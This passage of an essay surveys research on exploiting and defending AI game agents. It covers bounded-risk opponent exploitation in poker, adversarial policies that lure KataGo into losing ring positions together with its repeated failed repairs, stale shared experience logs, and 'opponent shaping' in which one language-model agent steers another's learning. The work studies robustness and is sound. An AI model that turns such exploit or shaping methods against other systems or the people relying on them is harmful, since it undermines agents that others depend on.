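| New | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The record of past hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings, even against new opponents, but none of these opponents adapted. Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent's safety by playing it against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. This is a weak test, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock also breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but it loses every round to one who notices and plays paper.

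Caen and colleagues' agent had more mixed results. During training, it moved towards a best response against weak opponents and stayed closer to equilibrium against strong ones. Across twelve opponents, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy, but most of this came from a gain of 0.821 against the most reckless opponent. Its average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04, and it did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of them.

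*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) explicitly limits how much an agent can expose itself to losing when it tries to exploit an opponent. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. When a frequency is clearly more than ten percentage points from its equilibrium level, the agent builds a cautious model of the opponent. It then computes a strategy against an imaginary player who follows this model with weight p and otherwise plays as well as he can. Before using that strategy, the agent calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win from it, and rejects it if the amount exceeds a budget.

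For the opponent who favours rock, this computation would give equal thirds when p is below two-thirds, a mix of rock and paper when p is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, and only paper when p is higher. It can therefore produce the better compromise in the earlier table, rather than just a mix of paper and the equilibrium strategy.

The budget limits the agent's expected loss against any opponent, including one who knows the agent's current strategy and adapts to it. This limit holds even if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong, though the agent may then miss some gains. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em, the agent gained 0.209 on average against 24 flawed opponents. A half-and-half mixture of equilibrium play and a best response gained 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. In another test, an opponent displayed an obvious habit, then switched to a best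 response once the agent started exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

The agent gives up much of the possible gain for this safety. Its gain of 0.209 was only 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have made, partly because small habits take so long to confirm. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Of twelve opponents with small, scattered mistakes, the agent exploited one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

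Pooling could help a great deal here because, by the same figures, a thousand instances facing opponents with the same habit would probably need fewer than a hundred hands each to confirm it. More records would let the operator exploit more habits sooner, while the limit on losses would still come from calculation. But that limit applies to each instance separately, so an institution that deceived all thousand at once could win up to 150 chips per round of hands.

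### More players and shared interests

With three players, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss coins independently, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree to always match, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. If the pair also picks its side at random each round, the third player cannot do better with any strategy.

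Copies of one system can create such a problem without any agreement. Dewey and colleagues played Solly against two instances of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in three-player Liar's Poker. Both instances based their bids on the same predictable calculation, so one could infer a lot about the other's hand from its bids. One instance gained 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Solly had won $17 per 100 hands against two experienced human players, but the standard error was $15, so this may have been luck. A trained exploiter won about 0.25 of a possible 2 units a round from two copies of Solly.

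Shared interests weaken the guarantee even with two players. In the equilibrium of the general-sum inspection game from earlier, the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time and averages −0.5. But if the individual always complies, which doesn't lower his own payoff, she wastes more inspections and averages −0.67. Inspecting half the time would guarantee her an average of −0.5 whatever he does.

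A player can find a guarantee like this in any game with known payoffs by treating everyone else as a single hostile opponent. The guarantee may be poor, as it is for the third person in the coin game. This method also leaves out opportunities to cooperate, which are often the main reason to deal with the other side.

### Which dealings with institutions are like these games

Inspections probably come closest to meeting the conditions. A customs service that can open only a few of each day's containers can choose them at random, with probabilities that reflect what each might hide. Smugglers then gain little from studying its past choices. The same applies to patrols and tax audits, although inspectors also have to consider the burden on honest people.

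A lawsuit over a fixed sum is only roughly a zero-sum game. One side receives what the other pays, but both sides also pay lawyers and may gain from settling, and the judge's ruling can change the rules for later cases. Traders think Liar's Poker teaches skills useful in auctions for government bonds and electricity. But auctions usually have more than two bidders, so the three-player version is the closer comparison, and it has no equilibrium guarantee. A regulator may want a company to succeed as long as it behaves safely, and can write a new rule if the company finds a way around the old one.

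The difficulty of simulating institutions may be an even greater obstacle. Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". A Stratego simulator needs only the rules of Stratego, but a simulator of a competition authority would need to include every action the authority might take and how much it values each result. A simulator built from records of the authority's past decisions would have the same flaw as the economic models that Lucas criticised.

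## Weaknesses that every copy shares

An operator that can't calculate an equilibrium strategy may still have an AI system that beats nearly everyone it meets. If the operator runs a thousand copies of that system, they all have the same skills and make the same mistakes. An opponent who finds one mistake can exploit it against all of them.

Suppose a smuggling ring has to sacrifice 200 loads to work out how to fool one system, and can then get ten extra loads past each instance before customs changes anything. Attacking a single inspector wouldn't be worthwhile, because the ring would lose 200 loads to gain ten. The same would be true of a thousand separately trained systems with unrelated flaws, because the ring would have to repeat the search for each one. But if all thousand are copies of one system, the ring loses 200 loads once and gains 10,000. The attack becomes profitable with more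 than 20 copies.

This is true even if pooling doesn't make flaws more common. If each system has a 5% chance of a particular flaw, about 50 of a thousand separately trained systems will have it. The average is the same for a thousand copies of one system, but there is a 5% chance that all of them have the flaw and a 95% chance that none do. Pooled learning should also remove the mistakes that ordinary opponents punish, since some copy will soon meet such an opponent. The mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that ordinary play doesn't reveal.

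### How a weak player beats KataGo

The best-studied case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. It searches possible moves before each turn, and with enough search it is much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

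The researchers could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but their method didn't use direct access to its weights. They trained a new neural network, the attacker, from scratch in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

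The finished attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More look-ahead reduced KataGo's losses, but with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

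The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them.

### From one program to its rivals

An operator might try to limit the damage by running several different systems. The trained attacker did much worse against superhuman Go programs it had never played, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. If these win rates held, an operator that split a thousand contests evenly between KataGo and Leela Zero would lose about 517 of them to this attacker, instead of 973 with KataGo alone.

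People had far more success using the method against other bots. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a highly ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the same idea against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, whose code is not public.

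Different weights therefore help protect an operator from an attacker that has learned one program's exact replies, but help much less against a person who understands how the attack works in general. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that the common weakness comes from self-play. A program that only plays an opponent as strong as itself, with the same way of reasoning, may learn to judge groups of stones by a method that fails badly on rings. If so, organisations that train their systems in similar ways may develop similar weaknesses, even if they never share weights or data.

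Opponents can also pool what they learn. Anyone who read about one player's discovery about rings could use it for as long as the programs remained unchanged. A lesson about a fixed policy's weaknesses keeps its value, just as a measurement of a gate's width does.

### What a winning record shows

A win rate averages results against the opponents a system has faced, and those may never have included the best-responding opponent that determines its exploitability.

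OpenAI Five, an AI system that plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2, has one of the largest records against the public. In April 2019 OpenAI let anyone assemble a team and challenge the system, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. If none of those teams tried a particular strategy, and they were typical of the public, then probably fewer than one team in a thousand would think of trying it. But the record wouldn't show how well the strategy works, and one well-publicised win could lead many teams to adopt it.

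The system's 42 losses came from 29 teams, so 13 were to teams that had already beaten it. Luck alone doesn't easily explain so many repeat losses. Teams won about 0.6% of their games overall, and at that rate the 29 winning teams would have won only about two more games between them if each had played ten more. Some of these teams may have been much stronger than average, and others may have found a tactic that kept working. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

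The two-month Generals.io trial is the best evidence of a fixed policy holding up against people who had time to study it. Straka and colleagues ran the same weights on two accounts, so an exploit found against one account would also have worked against the other. In the official weekly standings, the agent led the best other player by 3 to 10 rating points in the first four weeks and by 17 to 20 in the last three. Part of that increase may come from the rating system, which raises a player's displayed rating as it plays more games and the estimate becomes more certain.

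The two strongest humans also showed no sign of catching up. Together they won 28% of their 291 games during the trial and 3 of 15 against the same weights over roughly the next three months. Over both periods, the agent's record was 189–67 against one and 32–18 against the other. Fifteen games are too few to detect a small improvement, but neither player had found a reliable way to win.

KataGo had a similar reputation until somebody trained a program to beat it. The Generals.io agent's recorded opponents were people and existing bots, and neither of the two main bots it faced had been built to exploit it. Its training gives no particular reason to expect it to be safer than KataGo. It learned only from games against its current self, whereas OpenAI Five also practised against its own earlier versions. Straka and colleagues did deploy an average of the weights from roughly the last thousand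 rounds of training, which they think helps the agent stay able to handle strategies it no longer meets in self-play. The average beat the latest weights in direct games, but this result also measures only ordinary strength.

Research on a card game compares ordinary strength and exploitability more directly. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) studied ByteRL, the winner of a 2022 competition, which chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't look ahead. Rubin built an agent that considers several plans for each turn, samples the cards its opponent might be holding and picks the plan that does best on average. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

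Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each agent until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the agent that looked ahead. In an even game, a best-responding opponent could therefore gain at least 40 percentage points against ByteRL and at least 12 against the other agent.

The two agents were less closely matched than these figures suggest. In the direct games, the agent with look-ahead sampled 64 possible situations per turn, without a list of the cards in its opponent's deck. In the attack test, it had that list but sampled 16 situations per turn. Increasing the number to 64 in the attack test raised the attacker's win rate to 69.3%, so sampling more situations didn't make the agent safer here.

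A long run of wins shows that a system is unlikely to lose to opponents like those it has already met. Rivals may then have to look for a special weakness, because ordinary good play won't be enough. The past wins don't put an upper limit on how much a rival would gain by finding one.

### Repairing every copy at once

An operator can send a repair to every copy as easily as it sent out the original mistake. Training the repair costs the same however many copies there are, and the operator can use one copy's loss to protect the other 999. If customs could fix its system after the smuggling ring's first 100 extra loads, the ring would never recover the 200 it had given up. The ring would therefore have a reason to wait and strike everywhere on the same night.

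KataGo's repairs are a good test of this reply. Wang and colleagues made the first repair themselves. Their earliest attacker beat KataGo, when KataGo played without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They added a rule against such passes, and that attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got the attacker that builds rings.

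KataGo's developers responded to the rings in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions taken from the attack. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network they released the following May, even when KataGo used only 32 steps of look-ahead. Anyone who downloaded the new network received the repair. But after further training against repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead. The extra training took 1,155 GPU-days, or about twelve days on a hundred graphics processors.

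Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against later versions.

| KataGo network | Training against attacks | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 steps |
| May 2023 | Positions from the first ring attack | 47% | 4,096 steps |
| December 2023 | More than twice as much training of this kind | 65% | 4,096 steps |
| May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 steps |

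Each row has a different attacker, so the table doesn't measure the repairs alone. At 65,536 steps of look-ahead, the attacker used against the December 2023 network won 27% of its games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Their next attacker won 56% at the same setting, although KataGo had received more repairs by then.

Another attack on the December 2023 network doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps, and training it took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

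Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo partly against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, trained against that final version, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 steps. A separate attacker, which had never met the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of its games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the repairs had made attacks harder for an opponent with limited computing power.

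The third defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The transformer learned from scratch by self-play and reached the level of a top professional. A modified ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

A repair can be sent to every copy, but the copies receive only what the repaired system has learned. A person who understands one ring attack can easily defend against rings of other shapes and sizes. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training data but kept losing to variations that look almost the same to a human. If pooled copies have this problem, a repair could reach a thousand of them overnight and still leave them all vulnerable to the next variation.

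The defender's position looks better when judged by computing power than by win rates. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. A large pool under attack would get some of them from its opponents, who would have used their own computing power for the search. This is an inference from their figures, and the operator would still lose at least once to each new attack.

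Secrecy could also help. The researchers could practise against a private copy of KataGo for as long as they wanted without its developers noticing. If an operator keeps a system's weights on its own machines, opponents have to practise in contests that the operator can record, and the operator could change the system while an attack is still developing. Tseng and colleagues suggested such defences but did not test them. Secrecy has limits, though, since people learned the ring attack from games against an open program and then used it on closed ones.

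### Go programs in 2026

The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026 with ordinary play and a modest head start of two extra stones in each game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how he changed his approach in the second game after losing the first heavily. He opened with a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He again avoided fighting in the deciding game and won by 11.5 points, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

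These accounts describe conventional play, with no ring traps, so the match shows little about whether the old weakness remains. It does give a sense of how large that weakness was, because the best human player needed two extra stones to win a match by ordinary play, while Pelrine had used rings to beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat even the best Go programs by pretending to play like fools. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said this works even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. His description closely resembles the ring attacks, but he didn't name a version of any program, so he may have been talking about networks several years old.

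KataGo's developers have since moved to transformer networks, and in September 2026 the KataGo project reported that the new networks' training was fast and healthy. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to rings, so changing the architecture is unlikely to fix the weakness by itself. But the new networks differ from that transformer and were trained differently, so someone would need to train a new attacker against them to find out whether they share the weakness.

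## Keeping a shared pool of experience current

KataGo's developers trained each fix on attacks they had already seen, and the next attacker used a slightly different one. Any operator of a large pool has a similar problem, because most entries in its log describe opponents as they used to be. The operator has to decide what those entries are still useful for.

### Five ways to respond to a changing opponent

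Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with opponents who change. To see the differences, suppose a smuggler used the North gate on 70% of nights for a year. Customs caught him there four nights ago, and he has used the South gate ever since.

| Response | What the learner does | Where the inspector goes tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Treats the opponent as fixed and uses the whole record | North, his usual gate over the year |
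| Forget | Keeps updating on recent records and drops old ones | South, his gate since the catch |
| Respond to a target opponent | Prepares for one assumed type, such as an opponent who does as much harm as he can | Either gate, by tossing a coin |
| Learn a model | Works out how the opponent behaves and plans around it | South for three more nights, then North, if smugglers usually return after a week |
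| Theory of mind | Assumes that the opponent is modelling the learner too | North, if he expects her to wait for him at South |

The groups run from the simplest to the most complex, though Hernandez-Leal and colleagues caution that the most complex solution need not be the most elegant. Theory of mind can backfire. If the smuggler expects the inspector to reason her way back to North, he stays at South, and she would have done better with the simpler method.

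The best choice depends on how the opponent changes. A window of recent records works well when the change is slow, but after an abrupt change the records are out of date until new ones replace them. A learner that stores a model of each routine can recover faster, provided the opponent switches to a routine the learner has already modeled.

This is probably where a pool helps most. Suppose the log shows that a gang's smugglers follow one of two routines, using North on either 70% or 30% of nights. An inspector who knows this needs about ten nights to identify the current routine with odds of roughly 30 to 1. Without the log, she would need more than eighty nights to estimate the percentage with a standard error of five points. A thousand instances will have met far more routines than a single instance would, so an opponent has fewer unfamiliar ones to switch to. The stored models don't help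 if he invents a new routine.

### Reweighting and dating old records

Old records can also stay useful if the learner corrects them for what has changed. Suppose the inspector searches North once a night, and a search takes 60 minutes if there is contraband and 10 minutes if there isn't. Last year, when the smuggler used North on 70% of nights, her searches took 45 minutes on average. He now uses it on 20% of nights. She can correct last year's records by weighting each one from a night with contraband by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and each of the others by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The weighted average is 20 minutes, which is correct for his present behaviour. She needs to estimate how often he uses North now, but she doesn't need to time any new searches.

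Each weight, called an importance ratio, is the probability of the recorded action under the other side's current policy divided by its probability under that side's policy when the action was recorded. The method becomes unreliable when the two policies differ too much. If the smuggler used South on only 1% of nights last year and uses it on 80% now, each South record gets a weight of 80. About ten of a thousand records would then carry four-fifths of the total weight.

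In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tried this correction on teams of agents that learn together. Such agents usually train on random samples from a replay memory, a store of past experience that they reuse. As the agents improve, the memory fills with records of how their teammates used to behave. Earlier researchers had kept the memory short or switched it off.

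The paper also tests a simpler remedy, dating each record. The neural network receives two extra inputs, together called a fingerprint: the number of the training round and the share of random moves that agents were making at that stage. With these inputs, the network can learn how the value of a move changed over training, so there is no need to discard the early records or give them less weight.

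They tested both methods in the video game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers against an equal number of enemies. Each soldier was a separate learner that saw only part of the map. Agents without a replay memory did poorly, and ordinary replay did better in every case despite the outdated records. For networks without a memory of earlier moves in the same battle, reweighting helped a little and fingerprints helped much more. Networks with such a memory gained less, and in the three-soldier battles gained nothing from either method. These networks could already infer a record's age from the behaviour in it, since a team that makes many random moves must be early in training.

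In these experiments the changing agents were teammates, and the researchers knew their exact policies at every stage. The enemy was the game's own program, which did not learn, so the results apply most directly to a pool's records of its own instances. An operator that releases new weights every three months still has the old ones, so it can calculate how likely an instance was to make a given move at the time and how likely it would be now. For an outside opponent, the operator has to estimate both probabilities from the opponent's behaviour. Recording the date is easier, but a pool that faces a thousand opponents would also need to record which opponent it faced, because they don't all change at the same time.

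### Training against an archive of past opponents

A learner may also need old records because opponents can return to old strategies. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it did at the two gates. In rock-paper-scissors, a system that trains only against its latest version may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version each time without getting better overall.

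Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this by training against the whole past. In each round the learner counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy and plays a best response. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues put fictitious play in the "ignore" group because it assumes a fixed opponent. It therefore reacts slowly when a particular smuggler changes gates. But when two learners both use it in a two-player zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium, as the mathematician Julia Robinson proved the same year. In rock-paper-scissors, each move's share of the archive slowly approaches one-third.

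A learner also needs some randomness against an opponent who knows its method and could otherwise predict every move. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called smooth fictitious play, which adds random noise to the estimated payoffs before choosing a move. With the right amount of noise, regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

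Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, uses the archive more efficiently. It plays the archived strategies against one another and weights them by an equilibrium among them, rather than by how often they occurred. It then trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the archive. In rock-paper-scissors, if the archive contains only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the archive, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can gain against that mixture, so training stops.

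DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in its own league built on the same idea. Its main agents played against one another and frozen copies of past agents, with more games against the copies that beat them most often. The league also included agents called exploiters, some of which trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, because their job was to find mistakes for the main agents to correct.

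Recent projects use language models in similar ways. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a model reads a written summary of the opponent's average past policy and writes a new policy to beat it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that improves game-playing programs in stages. When progress against the current benchmark opponent levels off, the system confirms its best program in a separate tournament, freezes it and makes it the next benchmark, so that programs don't keep specialising in one opponent's flaws. However, in a game like rock-paper-scissors, successive champions could still cycle, with the newest losing to an older one. Testing each new champion against an archive of past ones would reveal this.

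An archive of past opponents protects a system only from strategies like those in it, as KataGo's defeats after each repair showed. The system also has to be able to play the archived opponents again, as AlphaStar's league could by restarting any past agent. This isn't possible with an opponent such as a regulator, which can't be restarted from a log of its decisions.

### Testing a lesson before adopting it

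A pool's operator can check a new lesson against past opponents before sending it to every instance. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on language-model agents. Its method, OASE, changes a short list of written rules that each agent follows and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Four agents competed over 15 generations. In each generation, a language model proposed four revisions of every agent's rules. OASE simulated each revision and the existing rules 64 times against opponents from the last eight generations. Both sets of rules faced the same opponents and random events, which halved the variance of the estimated difference in payoff. OASE adopted a revision only if it raised the average payoff by at least 0.005. If several passed, it favoured those with larger gains and those that differed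 more from the other agents' rules.

The main test was a sealed-bid auction. Each agent valued the item at a random amount between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. With four bidders, the equilibrium is to bid three-quarters of one's value. Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with agents that revised their rules from experience without any test. After training, they searched for a better strategy against each group. The best they found gained 0.010 against the OASE agents and 0.049 against the others. A bidder earns 0.05 per auction on average when everybody plays the equilibrium, so an outsider could have roughly doubled that income against the others. The search was limited, and a better one might find larger gains.

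In a second game, four firms chose how much to produce without knowing one another's costs. OASE again ended closer to equilibrium, but only slightly, at a final distance of 0.065 compared with 0.077.

OASE adopted fewer than one revision per generation across all four agents, while the other method adopted about four. In the auction, OASE mainly stopped agents from drifting away from rules that were already fairly good. Zhang and colleagues did not run OASE without the acceptance test, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of the method's other parts. An operator can expect at least some benefit from testing, since one bad revision would otherwise reach every instance. But OASE could rerun its past opponents exactly from their saved rules, whereas an operator facing real firms would have to simulate them.

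### Can language models track an opponent?

These methods assume that an agent will use the evidence it has about an opponent. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, bargain over the price of an item 20 times. Both copies could read all their past negotiations. The researchers tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as to be cunning or to value fairness. In most combinations, the model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

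The researchers then added the two steps of fictitious play. First, a model studied the history and imitated the opponent. Then the agent drafted several strategies, simulated the rest of the negotiation against the imitation with each one, and chose the strategy with the best result. The agent already had the records but needed a procedure for using them. With these steps, its results improved significantly over repeated negotiations, without any change to its weights.

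Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They trained simple statistical tools to read a model's estimate of the opponent's strategy from its internal activity. In repeated two-choice games, these internal estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated. In about 95% of games, a best response to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model did.

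The models also updated their estimates less accurately as a game went on. By the tenth round, the match between their updates and ideal ones had fallen below half its initial level, and the later updates were generally too small. The opponents never changed strategy, so the study doesn't measure how models handle a switch, but a model that underreacts to new evidence would presumably be slow to detect one.

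In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested how quickly models and people recover when an opponent changes strategy partway through a game. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4. This is weak evidence about whether models or people adapt faster, because only ten people took part and Singh and colleagues describe the models as slower in their introduction, which contradicts their own results table.

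### Shaping what an opponent learns

The opponent who switched from Top to Bottom misled a learner by following a plan worked out in advance. Researchers can also train an AI agent, called a shaper, to influence what another agent learns. This is known as opponent shaping. Early methods built the opponent's learning rule into the shaper's own, so they required knowing that rule, and they considered only the opponent's next update. Newer methods treat many rounds of the opponent's learning as one long game and reward the shaper for its total score.

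*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the newer approach to two copies of a small language model. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20 rounds to improve its own score. The other, the shaper, updated only after the learner had updated five times, and it kept a count of everything that happened in between.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
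|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average points per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first reduced its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. In an extra test, an ordinary learner with a fuller record of the game did not get the same results, so the shaper's advantage didn't come from better information alone.

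The earlier conclusion that a learner is safe in a zero-sum game applies to learners with low regret. The result in matching pennies doesn't contradict it, because that learner used a standard training method that doesn't ensure low regret.

In the stag hunt, two players can earn a high payoff by cooperating or settle for a low one that needs no trust. Ordinary learners usually ended up with the low payoff, while the shaper led its partner to cooperate and both earned more. An operator could use shaping in the same way with a firm that wants to cooperate but doesn't yet trust the operator. Each player in these games had two choices, and the learner trained only on its latest 20 rounds. A pool that tests each revision against an archive might be harder to steer, but none of these experiments tried shaping against such a pool.

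### Rogers' paradox

All of these methods depend on somebody collecting new observations. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this dependence can cancel the benefit of sharing. When the world changes and copying takes little effort, a population whose members can copy one another may be no better off than one where everyone has to learn for themselves.

Suppose a thousand independent inspectors each need to know a gang's current route. Explorers investigate, which takes 40% of the night but always gives the right answer, so they each get 0.6 of a full night's work done. Copiers use last night's answer from a randomly chosen colleague, which takes no time. Each night, the gang has a 10% chance of changing to a new route.

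If almost everybody explores, a copier's answer is right 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9. Explorers see this and start copying. As copying spreads, copiers more often copy each other, and their answers may be many nights old. The switching stops when five-sixths of the inspectors copy. At that point, two-thirds of all answers are right on an average night, and 60% of copied answers are right the next night. Copying and exploring are both worth 0.6, the same as the inspectors would get if copying were impossible.

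Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to simulations of this kind. A thousand simulated people could explore at a penalty, copy another person or ask the AI without penalty. The AI learned from the whole population at every step, so it was right as often as the average person. The population's long-run success was about 0.58 with or without the AI. It didn't rise when copying the AI carried a lower penalty or was more reliable than copying another person.

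They then tried two forms of selective copying. In one, the AI was unavailable whenever exploring had the higher expected value. People relied on the AI much less, but the population still did no better in the long run. In the other, people got the AI's answer first and explored if it was wrong, a strategy other researchers had proposed in 2007 for human copying. This raised long-run success, though by less when the world changed very quickly.

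The inspector example shows why the second strategy works. Suppose all the inspectors copy first, then investigate on the same night if the copied route is wrong. Every inspector ends the night with the right answer, so the next night's copies are wrong only if the gang has moved. If there is a 10% chance of a move each night, an inspector gets the full 1.0 on 90% of nights and 0.6 on the rest, for an average of 0.96. With a 50% chance, the average would be 0.8. However, the strategy depends on recognising failure, and an inspector who finds an empty road may not know whether the gang has moved or stayed at home.

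### A pool under one operator

Rogers' inspectors compete, and each one stops exploring when copying scores higher. An operator can instead assign explorers. If ten instances investigate each night and the other 990 use the explorers' answers from the night before, the copiers average 0.9 and the whole pool almost 0.9. This improves on Rogers' setup because the explorers can't switch to copying, and every copier uses an answer from an instance that investigated. The operator could bring the paradox back by training each instance to maximise its own score, since that would penalise the ten that explore.

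Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, simulated something close to central control. A program tracked how well each source of knowledge was likely to perform and told each of a thousand simulated people whether to explore, copy a neighbour or ask one of three AI systems. The share of people with the right behaviour settled at 92.6%, compared with 57.8% when people chose their own sources. People could learn only from near neighbours, and one AI system was always unavailable, so central direction seems able to remove the paradox even when sharing is incomplete.

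Delay still matters. If the explorers' answers take four nights to reach the other instances, they are right 66% of the time and still worth using. After five nights they are right 59% of the time, and each instance would do better to investigate for itself. Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how often the AI learned from the population. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference, but infrequent updates reduced the population's success, especially when the world changed quickly.

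Neither set of simulations includes an opponent. In both, the world changes at a fixed rate however many people copy, and Collins and colleagues leave the possibility that AI itself speeds up the change for later work. A gang that loses loads to a thousand well-informed inspectors has a strong reason to change its route more often. In the inspectors' example, answers from the night before are more useful than independent investigation only while the chance of a change is below 40% a night. If sharing pushes the chance above that, it would be better for every instance to investigate independently.

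A shared log can also make it hard to see how little the instances are exploring. Suppose one instance finds the gang on the south road, and 990 others read its entry and record "south road" in their own notes the next day. The log now appears to hold 991 observations, most of them a day newer than the only real one. With either reweighting or dating, the copied entries would count as fresh evidence. To prevent this, all entries, including copies, need to record which instance made the original observation and when.

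## What real contests show about the speed of adaptation

The gang's 10% chance of changing its route each night in the last example was made up for the calculation. Researchers have measured how fast lessons lose their value in several real contests, most thoroughly in malware detection and the stock market. A measured decline doesn't prove that an opponent reacted, because conditions may have changed for other reasons, or the original lesson may have been a fluke.

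### Malware detectors

Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, and its writers want it to get past detectors. Security companies train classifiers on large shared collections of samples to sort apps into harmful and harmless. This resembles pooled learning, since a sample found on one phone can help protect every phone that receives the updated classifier.

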